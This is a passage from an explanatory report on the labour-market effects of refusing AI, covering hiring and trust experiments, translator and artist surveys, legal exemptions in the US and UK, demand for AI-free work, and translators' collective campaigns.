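Refusers who lose a job need to find another, so it matters how recruiters respond to AI skills. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) tested this in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*. They showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and asked which candidate they would invite to an interview. Some candidates listed AI skills, with or without a certificate. The table gives results for pairs with no difference in age or education.

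| Job | How often recruiters chose the candidate with AI skills | Recruiters positive about AI skills | Recruiters negative about them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineer | 60–72% | 73% | 22% |
| Office assistant | 55–60% | 70% | 25% |
| Graphic designer | about 50–62% | 49% | 44% |

Stephany and colleagues estimate that when recruiters had to choose between two candidates, AI skills raised a candidate's overall chance of being chosen from 50% by 8 to 15 percentage points. The candidate without them was therefore chosen only 35–42% of the time. The disadvantage was greatest for engineers. Designers who merely said they had AI skills gained almost nothing, so a designer who leaves AI off a CV probably loses little.

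The experiment doesn't measure how much refusing to use AI hurts a candidate's chances of getting work, because none of the CVs included such a refusal. It also measured invitations to interviews rather than job offers. Some of the engineers' skills were for building AI products, and a developer who uses a coding assistant may not have those skills. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the research.

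Older professionals who refuse AI could have more trouble finding a new job than younger ones who refuse it. When recruiters compared a software engineer of about 60 with one of about 32, and neither had AI skills, they chose the older one about 38% of the time. For graphic designers, they chose the older one about 30% of the time. Listing AI skills removed most of the older engineers' disadvantage but helped older designers less.

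### Managers trust AI users less

Using AI can count against people once they have a job. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker reported six studies of this in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. In five, participants played games for real money, and their earnings depended on whether they chose to trust someone. The sixth was a field study in which academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students, according to בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר*, an article on an Israeli science site.

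Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI*, describes an experiment in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI. They trusted 68% of employees who had worked without AI and 24% of those who had used it. The supervisors did not judge the quality of the work.

Accounts of the study differ on whether the employer's policy matters. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even where the employer encourages AI. בליזובסקי reports that they lose trust where AI is merely allowed, but that the loss is smaller and no longer statistically significant where the employer explicitly encourages it. The second account is more specific, and it is compatible with a small loss that the experiment may have been unable to detect.

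The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) describes 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, in which people also trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers rated other workers after seeing how accurate they had been and how often they had followed an AI's recommendations. Following three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Workers also relied on AI less when others could see them using it, and their work got worse.

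These results seem to contradict the hiring experiment because managers and recruiters were judging different things. A recruiter who sees AI skills on a CV may expect the candidate to get more done. A manager reading a report may wonder whether the employee checked or even understood it. A developer could therefore benefit from listing AI skills on a CV but lose a manager's trust by using AI at work.

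Professionals who refuse AI gain from this distrust only if managers know which colleagues use it, and many users don't disclose it. The experiments also didn't record who kept their jobs. Tangermann writes that using AI hurts people's chances of promotion, but lower trust in a game is only indirect evidence of that. A manager may trust a developer who codes without AI and still prefer a colleague who finishes in half the time.

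Some bosses have turned against certain uses of AI. Tangermann describes the head of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages, and another chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. Both were complaining about colleagues' messages, and banning those doesn't protect a developer who refuses to use AI for code.

### Translators who turn down post-editing

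Translators were refusing machine work before ChatGPT. In the second half of 2022, Farrell (2022), in *Do translators use machine translation and if so, how*, surveyed about 450 professional translators, mostly freelancers. He found that 47% never accepted post-editing jobs, and that translators with more experience were less likely to take them. These percentages come from his counts:

| Years of experience | Never accept post-editing | Use machine translation in their own work |
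| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–12 | 29% | 69% |
| 13–19 | 45% | 68% |
| 20–28 | 50% | 72% |
| 29 or more | 62% | 70% |

Farrell asked the 47% why, and they could give several reasons. About 48% of them said they refused such jobs, 45% said the rates were too low and 29% had never been offered one. So only about 22% of all the translators gave outright refusal as a reason.

Many translators who refused post-editing still used machine translation in their own work. About 70% of all the translators did so at some point, and the rate was about the same for those who refused post-editing and those who accepted it. Many used it like a dictionary or for ideas.

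Of the translators who never used machine translation, about half said their texts were unsuitable for it and 43% said it harmed quality. About a third mentioned privacy, and 19% had clients who asked them not to use it. Two translators didn't want to help train software that could take their jobs. Most of these reasons were practical, and some have weakened as AI has improved.

Many translators in the 2024 British and Belgian surveys didn't post-edit either, but those figures also mix refusers with people whom nobody had asked.

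### What artists who refuse AI earn

Visual artists give some of the clearest accounts of refusing AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, including illustrators and graphic designers, between October 2025 and January 2026. They found that 85% never used generative AI in their work, most of them deliberately, and 99% disliked it.

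Refusing to use AI had not protected many respondents from losses. Of all respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 43% were neutral, and 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. Even if all of the 15% who used AI had lost income, at least 39% of respondents must have both avoided AI and lost income (54 − 15). So between 46% and 64% of those who never used AI reported a loss, assuming nearly everyone answered both questions.

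Their experiences varied. An illustrator and comics artist had a carefully chosen group of clients, many of whom came partly because the artist didn't use AI. Another illustrator said that the spread of AI images had brought in more customers. But one art director had been fired, and a graphic designer was living on a single freelance contract. The work was so specialised that it was hard to replace, which the designer put down to luck.

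Artists who refuse to generate images with AI may still have to work from AI-generated ones. Some clients sent such images as a starting point, and the artists would have lost more work if they had refused these jobs too.

The survey can't show whether the refusers would have earned more by using AI. Too few respondents used it for a useful comparison, and Jiang and colleagues recruited many participants through artists' social networks, where opposition to AI is common. People with a grievance were also more likely to answer. There seem to be no comparable income figures for translators or web developers who refuse AI.

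### Why established clients help

A freelancer with regular clients doesn't have to compete for every job. The clients already know that the work is good, and a new translator would have to learn their terminology and preferences. Income from these clients lets a translator who refuses AI turn down post-editing jobs from agencies. Beginners must win work from strangers, who are more likely to compare prices.

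But regular clients also leave. They retire, close, or appoint a manager who wants to try AI. If a refuser can't attract new ones, the number remaining is:

clients left = clients now × (1 − share lost each year)^years

A translator who has 12 regular clients and needs eight to make a living can last almost four years if 10% of them leave each year, but less than two years if 20% do. If the translator also wins one new client a year, a 10% annual loss would leave about ten clients, enough to carry on indefinitely, while a 20% loss would reduce the number towards five. Refusing to use AI therefore becomes riskier as it gives clients more reasons to leave, even if most of them stay in any one year.

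This fits Farrell's finding that experienced translators turned down post-editing more often. They may also have refused because they were closer to retirement, had savings, or disliked the work more. Others with the same experience may have refused, lost their work, and stopped translating before he ran his survey. Long experience alone doesn't bring loyal clients, and experienced translators lost more work than others on the freelance platform that Qiao and colleagues studied.

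### When an employer requires AI

Employees can't choose their clients, and their employers increasingly expect them to use AI. Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, has called using AI a baseline expectation. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon has urged its software engineers to use AI when it is helpful. Jiang and colleagues found that artists whose superiors encouraged AI use tended to have formal jobs, while those who were discouraged from using it were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients. One respondent's former boss had said that people "who want a future in this company need to embrace" AI.

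Fortune's *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (2026) describes a chief executive who dismissed most of his staff for failing to adapt to AI. The case is extreme, but it shows that refusal can be the stated reason for a dismissal.

An employer may also consider AI use when deciding whom to dismiss. In May 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* describes a suit that former staff filed in July. They allege that Meta used AI systems to help choose whom to lay off, and that it tracked and ranked how much AI each employee used. According to Allwork.Space, Meta says the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Those people could still have looked at any such rankings.

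Harter thinks employers shouldn't tie performance reviews to AI use, because employees may then use it unnecessarily to improve their scores. He would prefer that employers ask whether people are more productive. That would help someone who refuses AI and does excellent work without it, but not someone who takes twice as long as colleagues to do the same work.

### Religious exemptions in the United States

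Some American employees can refuse to use AI on religious grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 staff to accommodate an employee's sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause the business "undue hardship". The law also protects non-theistic beliefs, but it doesn't cover freelancers who work as independent contractors.

Osmonbekov reports that at least two people obtained exemptions from using AI in 2026. Erin Maus, a software engineer and practising Unitarian Universalist, got one from a technology company in May. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, asked for one in August. He had been a Humanist for 30 years and believed that handing decisions to AI would weaken his ability to judge what was true and act on it. The university met with him and his lawyer, discussed whether his beliefs were sincere, and granted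 the request on 25 September.

The university had no rule requiring AI, so it could easily exempt Durman. Maus's situation is closer to that of most web developers, because AI can do much of a software engineer's work. But employers granted both exemptions voluntarily, so neither case produced a court ruling that other workers could rely on.

The Supreme Court made requests for religious accommodation harder to reject in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who refused to work on Sundays. An employer must now show that an accommodation would impose substantial costs, rather than a minor inconvenience. The cost of exempting a worker from using AI would depend on the job and the size of the business.

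In the earlier example, a website needs 40 hours of work without AI and 20 with it. If a developer earns $50 an hour, exempting them from using AI adds $1,000 to the cost of each site. A small agency that charges $1,000 for a site would lose money on every site this developer built, and would probably have a good case for refusing the exemption. A bank with thousands of developers might hardly notice the extra cost. As AI gets better, exempting someone costs more, and the employer's case for refusing gets stronger.

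The exemption also doesn't cover every moral objection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, distinguishes religious beliefs from personal preferences and from political or economic views. A designer who objects only because AI companies used artists' work without permission, or because AI takes people's jobs, would probably not qualify. They might qualify if the objection came from a wider system of belief about human responsibility, as Durman's did.

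### Protected belief in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. An appeal tribunal set out the usual test in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). The belief must be genuine, serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also concern a weighty part of human life and be more than an opinion based on the information available at the time. The tribunal held that a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could qualify, and in 2020 another tribunal accepted ethical veganism.

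There seems to be no published ruling on an objection to AI. A translator who refuses because machine translations are bad is expressing an opinion about current technology, which would probably fail the test. A belief that people must never hand moral judgement to a machine would have a better chance.

A protected belief doesn't give the employee an automatic right to refuse. Unlike Title VII, British law has no separate duty to accommodate beliefs. The employee would usually have to argue indirect discrimination, meaning that a general rule to use AI puts people who share the belief at a disadvantage. The employer could defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as meeting clients' deadlines. The employer would find it harder to defend the rule if the employee could do the job almost as quickly without AI.

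### Why an exemption doesn't prevent redundancy

An exemption changes how someone may do a job, but it doesn't oblige the employer to keep the job. If a company with ten web developers decides it needs only six, it can include the exempt developer in the layoffs, as long as it isn't punishing that person for the belief or for requesting the exemption.

How the company chooses which developers to keep could matter legally. If it ranks them by how much AI they use, an exempt developer automatically comes last, and could argue that the company is penalising a refusal it had agreed to allow. The former Meta employees make a similar complaint, saying the company should have suspended its activity scores for people on protected leave. If the company instead keeps the developers who finish the most projects, the exempt developer may also come last, but would find it harder to show that religion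 was the reason.

Most US employers can dismiss staff at will and have broad freedom to cut jobs because of new technology, according to *Chinese Court Rules Employer Can’t Fire Worker Because AI Took His Job* (2026), a note by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Many other countries protect employees more strongly. In China, a panel decided that adopting AI is a business choice, and that an employer can't make staff bear the consequences through dismissal or demotion. That helps workers whom AI has replaced, but it may not help an employee who refuses an instruction to use AI.

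## Will clients pay for work done without AI?

Some clients will pay extra for work done without AI, but probably far fewer than surveys suggest. Most people say they value human work more, but in experiments with real money they paid about as much for work labelled as AI-made. Many clients who insist on a human, such as hospitals, want a qualified person to take responsibility for the result, and that person may use AI. The clearest demand for AI-free work comes from some authors, publishers and brands.

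### What a protected niche needs

In the earlier example, a worker who refused AI needed a premium of 3 on a market price of 11.74 to make up for the time AI would have saved. The client also has to be able to check that the work is AI-free. Otherwise a competitor can secretly use AI, charge the higher price and keep the time saved.

Clients who can't check will discount every seller's claim:

premium a client will pay = extra value of AI-free work × share of sellers telling the truth

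Suppose that only 60% of sellers who claim to work without AI are telling the truth, which is in line with what the Belgian freelancers admitted about machine translation. A seller who does refuse AI can then charge 3 extra only when the client values AI-free work at 5 extra (3 ÷ 0.6), which is 43% of the market price. Sellers who secretly use AI collect the same premium at a lower cost, so more sellers have a reason to use it secretly too.

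The risk of losing a client limits this. Quiet use pays as long as:

saving per job > chance of discovery per job × loss if discovered

If secretly using AI saves a freelancer 3 and the chance of discovery is 5%, it is profitable on average unless discovery would cost the freelancer more than 60. That is nearly three times the profit each freelancer makes in the example when everyone uses AI. A translator with a regular client might lose that much, but someone selling a single logo to a stranger would not.

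### What people say and what they pay

People consistently rate creative work lower when they think AI made it. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) describes 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants in which readers rated creative writing lower after learning that AI was involved. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites similar results for paintings and music, including a study in which people gave lower ratings to works they said they couldn't tell apart from human-made ones. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

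They didn't have to pay, however. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether such answers predict spending. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and gave the first part to 654 Americans. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do for it, and the researchers held them to their answers.

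The AI label lowered ratings of the story but not what people would pay to finish it. Average offers were about 18 cents and differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups. Even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same in both groups. The true difference could be as much as about 4 cents, so the experiment rules out a large premium for human writing but not a modest one. Participants were already halfway through the story, whereas someone choosing a book in a shop might avoid one labelled as AI-written.

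*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,025 people. Some designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions. Buyers then bid up to a dollar to play each game instead of a plain version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. Professionals, including 70 graphic designers, also did worse than the AI.

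Telling buyers whether a human or AI had designed a game made no clear difference to their offers. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers couldn't tell on their own which games humans had designed, and telling them that their money would go to the designer didn't raise their offers.

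Both sets of games relied on AI for the code, so the experiment tested whether buyers value a human designer rather than work done without AI. One minute of a game is also very different from a brand's new logo. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people might pay more for human work if they knew the person who made it, as many freelancers' clients do.

Evidence from a real market also gives little support to the idea that labeling work as human-made protects sellers. AI images crowded out established sellers on the image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, even though, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the marketplace has required sellers to label AI images since it began accepting them in December 2022.

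It is also unclear whether buyers who dislike AI object to every use of it. The researcher Colleen Kirk told Marketplace that she found no penalty when a person had developed the work and AI had only edited it. In the 16 experiments on creative writing, however, there was a penalty even when a human had collaborated with the AI. If Kirk's result holds for most clients, someone who uses AI only for corrections can charge as much as someone who refuses to use it.

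### Literary translation

Literary translation is the best candidate for an AI-free niche, because readers care about style and the translator's name often appears in the book. But publishers have started testing AI there too, mostly on commercial fiction and academic books:

- Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, announced a trial in late 2024. It asked authors' permission and planned a single round of editing, according to Publishers Weekly. The writers' organisation PEN America condemned the plan and called for more investment in translators.
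- In March 2025 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis said it would use AI to translate books into English. The Society of Authors objected to AI that developers had not trained fairly, as Publishers Weekly (2025) reported.
- Harlequin France, a romance publisher owned by HarperCollins, began testing machine translation with human post-editing through an agency called Fluent Planet. Translators' groups said that dozens of regular freelancers had lost their contracts. The publisher said it needed to contain costs after falling sales and had not translated any collection by machine alone, according to Particle.news' *Harlequin France Confirms AI-Assisted Translation Trial With Fluent Planet*.

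Readers have been less hostile than translators. In July 2026 a Chinese student used a program he had written to translate Haruki Murakami's new novel within hours of its release in Japan. The AI cost him $1.90, according to Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026). He had no licence, and no human read the translation before he put it online. The novel's most-liked review on the Chinese site Douban called the translation's quality astonishing, although the student found inconsistent nicknames and some stiff wording. Two people who had been posting their own translation took it down because they thought his was so faithful.

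Those readers got the book for almost nothing, before any Chinese publisher had released it, so their praise doesn't show what they would choose in a shop. An editor told the Chinese outlet Ziniu News that social science books are more vulnerable than novels, because fiction readers have favourite translators. But some readers of the AI version said they preferred it because human translators impose their own style.

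*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful comparison. Fifteen keen readers each read the openings of two recent novels in a published human translation and in one by AI agents. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they showed a clear preference for the human version, choosing it in 522 of 772 cases. The quality of the AI translations varied more within a book than that of the human ones.

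The same readers identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, little better than guessing. In 28 of 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. A publisher that values quality therefore still has a reason to hire a good translator, but most readers couldn't tell whether that translator had used AI.

Authors may do more than readers to protect translators who refuse to use AI. Marieke Heimburger, who chairs the German literary translators' association, told The Guardian that more authors now have contracts that forbid their publishers to use AI for translation. These authors are demanding work done without AI, not just a human who takes responsibility for it, though the wording of each contract determines whether a translator may still ask a chatbot for a synonym.

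Publishers have also begun to punish authors who hide their use of AI. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled a novel planned for spring 2027 because its author had not disclosed using AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that large book deals had collapsed over suspected AI use. But hiding AI use can be profitable, and Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose it.

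### Certified, medical and court work

A certified or sworn translation comes with a signed statement from the translator. US immigration rules, for example, require the translator to certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate it. The rules don't require the translator to work without AI, so a translator who corrects a machine draft can sign the same statement.

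In 2024 the US government issued a rule for hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money. If they use machine translation for critical texts, a qualified human translator must review it. This review is post-editing, so the rule can create work that some translators refuse to do.

Experts who defend human translators in these fields also mostly argue for human judgement. In *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025) recommend matching the amount of automation to a text's value, risk and useful life. For example, a social media post that nobody will reread carries little risk, while instructions for a patient need significant human oversight. The Finnish article *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* collects 14 responses from bodies such as the police language service and the board that registers legal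 interpreters. It concludes that human translators and interpreters remain indispensable, partly because of concerns about citizens' rights and data security.

This work could keep many people employed. US hospitals alone employ about 5,200 interpreters and translators, though many of these are interpreters. The requirement for a qualified person protects them whether or not they use AI. But if AI speeds up the checking, fewer qualified people can do the same work.

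### Confidential work

Some clients forbid AI because they don't want their documents on another company's computers. Moorkens and colleagues note that many firms stop their staff using ChatGPT and similar chatbots for this reason. A translator who never uses AI easily meets that condition.

However, such a client may object only to sending the text to an outside AI service. Translators can run smaller AI models on their own computers, and a law firm can set up a private system that its translators must use. Confidentiality is then no longer a reason to hire a translator who refuses to use AI.

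Farrell's 2022 survey gives a rough idea of the size of this niche. About 6% of the translators (19% of the 30% who never used machine translation) had clients who asked them not to use it. The share with at least one such client was probably higher, because translators who use AI for some clients may avoid it for others. But one such client may provide only a small part of a translator's income, and private AI tools have improved a lot since 2022.

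### Advertising and design

Some brands now promise not to use AI images. Dove promised in April 2024 never to use AI to create or distort images of women in its advertising. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that the baby products company Coterie keeps AI images out of its social media marketing. The clothing brand Aerie has built its advertising around real people. Its sales rose 23% in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, but nobody knows how much of that increase came from its stance on AI.

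Most of these promises rule out only some uses of AI. Dove's promise protects models and photographers more than graphic designers, who could still use AI to lay out the page around a real photograph.

Most advertisers also have a financial reason to use AI. Researchers at NYU and Emory University compared ads made by human experts, human-made ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. The fully AI-made ads got 19% more clicks, but an "AI-generated" label cut clicks by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both effects apply to the same ad, a labelled AI ad gets about 18% fewer clicks than a human one (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82).

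An advertiser that can hide its use of AI therefore does best by using it. *AI in disguise*, a study of 16 billion ad views, similarly found that AI images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. If enforced, laws requiring advertisers to label AI images could help human designers more than brands' voluntary promises.

Copyright gives clients another reason to want a human designer. A US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, so a company may not be able to stop others copying a picture that AI made alone. But the US Copyright Office accepts work made with AI's help if a person contributed enough of the creative expression. The client therefore needs a designer who shapes the result and can document having done so, but that designer can still use AI.

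### Websites and software

Paying clients who want websites coded without AI are harder to find. Some open-source projects, including the operating systems Gentoo Linux and NetBSD, restricted AI-generated code in 2024, partly because of copyright concerns. Volunteers write much of that code, so the restrictions create few paid jobs. A bank may forbid its developers to paste its code into a public chatbot, but it can still buy them a private coding assistant.

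Security worries are a reason to hire a careful reviewer, but they don't require the developer to type the code by hand. Visitors can't see how a site's code was written, though users may notice when AI leads to worse products. Zhang, a researcher quoted in Fortune, found a similar pattern to Demirer and colleagues, with many more new phone apps but fewer that got more than ten reviews. He didn't establish that AI caused the drop, and people may be unable to keep up with so many new apps.

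Some designers and small studios advertise AI-free work, and the comics artist mentioned earlier attracted clients that way. There seem to be no figures on how many such studios exist or what they earn.

### Labels, certificates and proof

Several organisations now offer labels for human work. The Authors Guild, the largest US writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. It allows minor uses of AI such as spell-checking and relies on authors to declare honestly how they wrote the book. The Not By AI badge, which people put on websites and artwork, requires at least 90% of the content to be made by humans. A client who sees either label therefore can't assume that the maker used no AI.

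Technical tools don't solve this problem. C2PA, a standard for recording where a digital file came from, can confirm which device or program produced the file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) explains that the standard can't confirm that a person worked without AI. For example, a translator could read an AI draft on a phone and type it into a new document, and the document's record would show no sign of AI. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) cites research showing that people can also forge watermarks, the hidden signals that mark AI output, to make human work look AI-generated.

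A client could get stronger proof by asking for drafts, screen recordings or a live session. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) warns that this can turn into surveillance, and proposes keeping only the minimum record needed to support the claim. It also warns that low-income workers may be unable to afford certification and that platforms may keep much of the premium.

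For now, clients mostly rely on knowing the person. This works for an illustrator with ten regular clients but is hard to extend to thousands of newcomers.

### How many people could these niches support?

Even a large literary market supports few translators. German publishers brought out 8,765 translated books in 2024, a record 15% of all new titles. If a full-time translator completes three books a year, that is enough work for about 2,900 people, assuming publishers use AI for none of the books. For English, The Markup (2025) mentions a database with between 800 and 1,400 translations of fiction and poetry. At the same rate, 1,400 books a year would support about 470 translators, equivalent to 0.6% of the interpreters and translators in the United States.

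Literary translation already pays poorly. German literary translators earn an average of €20,363 a year before tax, according to a survey by their association. PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing*, based partly on interviews with 17 translators and 20 editors, also documents poor pay in the United States. The European Union subsidises literary translation with up to €5 million a year. Judging by figures in Publishers Weekly, its grants supported about 540 books a year between 2021 and 2024, an average of at most about €9,200 a book. A public funder could require translation without AI, but funding on this scale would support few careers.

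Adding this 0.6% to the 6% from Farrell's survey suggests that AI-free niches could support perhaps one translator in fifteen. This estimate is very rough, because the figures come from different countries and years, and a translator with one confidential client may not earn a living from that work. It also leaves out loyal private clients, whom nobody has counted. There is too little evidence to make even a rough estimate for designers or web developers.

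The pay in these niches would fall if many displaced workers moved into them. Take a profession of 1,000 people in which 100 work in an AI-free niche. If 10% of the other 900 move in, the niche has 190 workers. If rates fall until all of them are fully booked, and a 1% price cut always increases orders by the same percentage, then:

new income ÷ old income = (new number of workers ÷ old number)^(−1 ÷ price elasticity of demand)

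| Increase in orders for each 1% cut in price | Change in income per worker |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 72% lower |
| 1% | 47% lower |
| 2% | 27% lower |

In the middle case, the German literary translators' average income would fall to about €10,700. Losses would be uneven, since a well-known translator might keep the same clients and rates while newcomers competed for the remaining work. Rare languages and demanding qualifications also keep newcomers out, but the qualifications needed for court and medical work protect translators who use AI as much as those who refuse it.

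## Can a profession that refuses together slow the change?

Workers who refuse together have sometimes delayed a new technology or made employers pay for it, mainly when employers could not get the work done elsewhere. Most translators lack that advantage. Associations of screen translators have campaigned against post-editing since 2021, but there is no clear sign that they have slowed it. Hollywood's screenwriters won much stronger rules on AI in 2023. Those rules protect a writer's pay and credit on each job, but not the number of jobs. That number has fallen sharply for other reasons.

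### What a profession can withhold

A profession can withhold its labour, its checking of AI's work, the material that developers use to train AI, or its permission to publish. Withholding labour or checking puts pressure on clients only if the people who carry on can't cover for those who stop. To cover all the work, they have to speed up by:

speed-up needed = 1 ÷ (1 − share who refuse)

If a fifth of translators refuse to use AI, the rest have to work 1.25 times as fast to cover all the work. If half refuse, the rest have to work twice as fast, which they can do if machine drafts halve the time a text takes. A boycott therefore needs more people as AI gets better.

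This assumes that the remaining translators know the right languages and subjects. If ten people translated medical texts from Finnish into Greek and eight refused, the other two would have to work five times as fast, and hospitals would soon notice the shortage.

Before ChatGPT, agencies were already managing without the many translators who didn't take post-editing work. Nearly half of the translators in Farrell's 2022 survey never accepted post-editing jobs, yet the service kept growing.

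Sakamoto (2019), in *Why do many translators resist post-editing?*, analysed a 2016 discussion among 16 project managers, most of them at British translation companies. They worried that skilled translators would stop working for them, or leave the industry, if post-editing became their main work. Sakamoto also checked the websites of 155 companies and found that 37 appeared to offer post-editing, while another 39 criticised machine translation. The managers' fear may have delayed some companies in adopting post-editing, but it didn't stop the industry from doing so.

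A publisher can replace a translator who refuses to use AI, but it can't publish a living author's novel without a contract. Moorkens and colleagues note that under the main international copyright treaty, a translation is subject to the rights of the original's author. Authors who forbid AI translation in their contracts may therefore protect translators better than translators do by refusing to use AI.

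### Does post-editing train the translator's replacement?

Some translators object to post-editing because they think it improves the software that is taking their work. *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, a translator's account of the industry, argues that every machine translation a person corrects helps improve that software.

The argument has a sound basis, because each corrected sentence gives a developer three matching texts: the original, the machine's draft and the version a professional accepted. The developer can then train the system to make the accepted version more likely and the draft less likely. An agency that does this with one client's manuals can expect its next drafts for that client to need fewer corrections.

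Today's large language models depend less on translators' corrections than older neural systems did. The older systems learned from parallel texts, meaning originals paired with their translations, and needed a great many for each pair of languages. Moorkens and colleagues explain that a language model can usually produce reasonable translations between two languages if it has seen text in both and some parallel text, even if little of the parallel text is in that pair. Developers can also have one model write translations and another grade them, then train on the best.

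By a rough calculation, a boycott would withhold little training text. A translator who works 220 days a year at 3,000 words a day produces 660,000 words. If 100,000 translators kept all their work from developers, that would remove 66 billion words a year, or 0.7% of a training set of ten trillion words. Professional translations are more useful for training, word for word, than ordinary web pages, and in a rare language they may make up most of the text that exists. But developers would still have every translation they had already collected.

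Refusing post-editing withholds little of a translator's own work from AI developers. Someone who translates a manual from scratch still gives the agency the original paired with its translation, which is also training material and may be of better quality. To keep the translation from developers, the translator needs a contract that forbids the client to reuse it.

Few freelancers can insist that their work not be used to train AI. Translation data tends to end up with large organisations through contracts or custom, according to Moorkens and colleagues, and translators' rights in it are legally untested. In an appeal published by ATLAS, an association that promotes their work, a group of French literary translators demand a simple way to refuse the use of their translations for training. European Union law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial data mining, but that doesn't help a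 translator who has signed away the relevant rights. Illustrators can also use software that makes small changes to an image, meant to mislead a model trained on it.

Refusing post-editing could hold back one agency's system, or AI translation in a language with few texts. It is unlikely to slow the improvement of the general models that most clients now use.

### What translators' associations have tried

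In 2021 ATRAE, the Spanish association of audiovisual translators, protested that Netflix's *Squid Game* had post-edited subtitles, and urged the major platforms to end the practice. The following year its French counterpart, ATAA, went further in *Machine-translated subtitling*, telling translators to reject post-editing jobs "systematically" and asking viewers to complain. ATAA, which had 550 members, was responding to a streaming platform whose subcontractors heavily used machine translation.

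The platform's representatives replied that they too opposed machine-translated subtitles. ATAA removed the company's name from its appeal but pointed out that subtitlers were still getting the same job offers. Freelancers often face this difficulty because the platform hires an agency, which may hire another, and the translator who refuses may never deal with the company that could change the terms.

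Literary translators have also campaigned with authors and film-makers. The collective En chair et en os ("in flesh and blood") published an appeal in the newspaper Libération in 2023. *Tenir closes les portes de la bergerie* (Rolland, 2023) describes support for the appeal from writers and film-makers around the world.

Two years later the collective joined the French literary translators' association in protesting against Harlequin France's switch to post-editing. ATLF (2025) says that Harlequin phoned its regular translators one by one to tell them their current contracts would be the last. The outside agency running the new system offered them a chance of lower-paid post-editing, which many refused. By then the publisher no longer depended on them, because the agency was recruiting its own freelancers. The translators had no notice period and no right to unemployment benefit, even after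 20 years. Refusing together while Harlequin still had unfinished translations and no other supplier would have put more pressure on it.

Most associations want better terms rather than a complete boycott of AI. AVTE (2024), the European federation of audiovisual translators, argues that post-editing rates are too low for the amount of thought it takes to correct a machine draft. But AVTE's *Sustainable Future in the World of Machine Translation* supports an "augmented translator" who controls the tools, and argues that the time saved could improve the work if companies introduced the tools properly. The Society of Authors wants developers to obtain consent, pay for what they use and disclose it. Nicola Solomon, then its chief executive, told The Next Web that nobody expected generative AI to be "un-invented".

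The French translators' society SFT consulted its members in late 2023, and 70% of those who answered considered post-editing a threat to their profession, according to Slator. The society responded with a position paper that warns clients about the drawbacks of AI and gives translators arguments to use with clients (SFT, 2024).

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these campaigns changed rates or the amount of post-editing. The campaigns may have made some publishers more cautious, but there is no sign of a wider effect in agencies' offers to subtitlers.

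### The shortage of subtitlers

Subtitlers have also withheld their labour without organising, by leaving the profession. In the early 2020s, as streaming platforms ordered more foreign-language programmes, the industry began to talk of a "talent crunch". Moorkens and colleagues write cautiously of anecdotal reports of departures and claims of a shortage. Companies denied that low pay was the cause, but respondents to the 2022 ELIS survey suggested that better rates would help.

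A shortage of workers normally raises pay until enough of them return, but there is little evidence that this happened in subtitling. Some individuals may have negotiated better rates, but an agency cut its offer to the Czech subtitler described earlier by 70% when it switched to post-editing.

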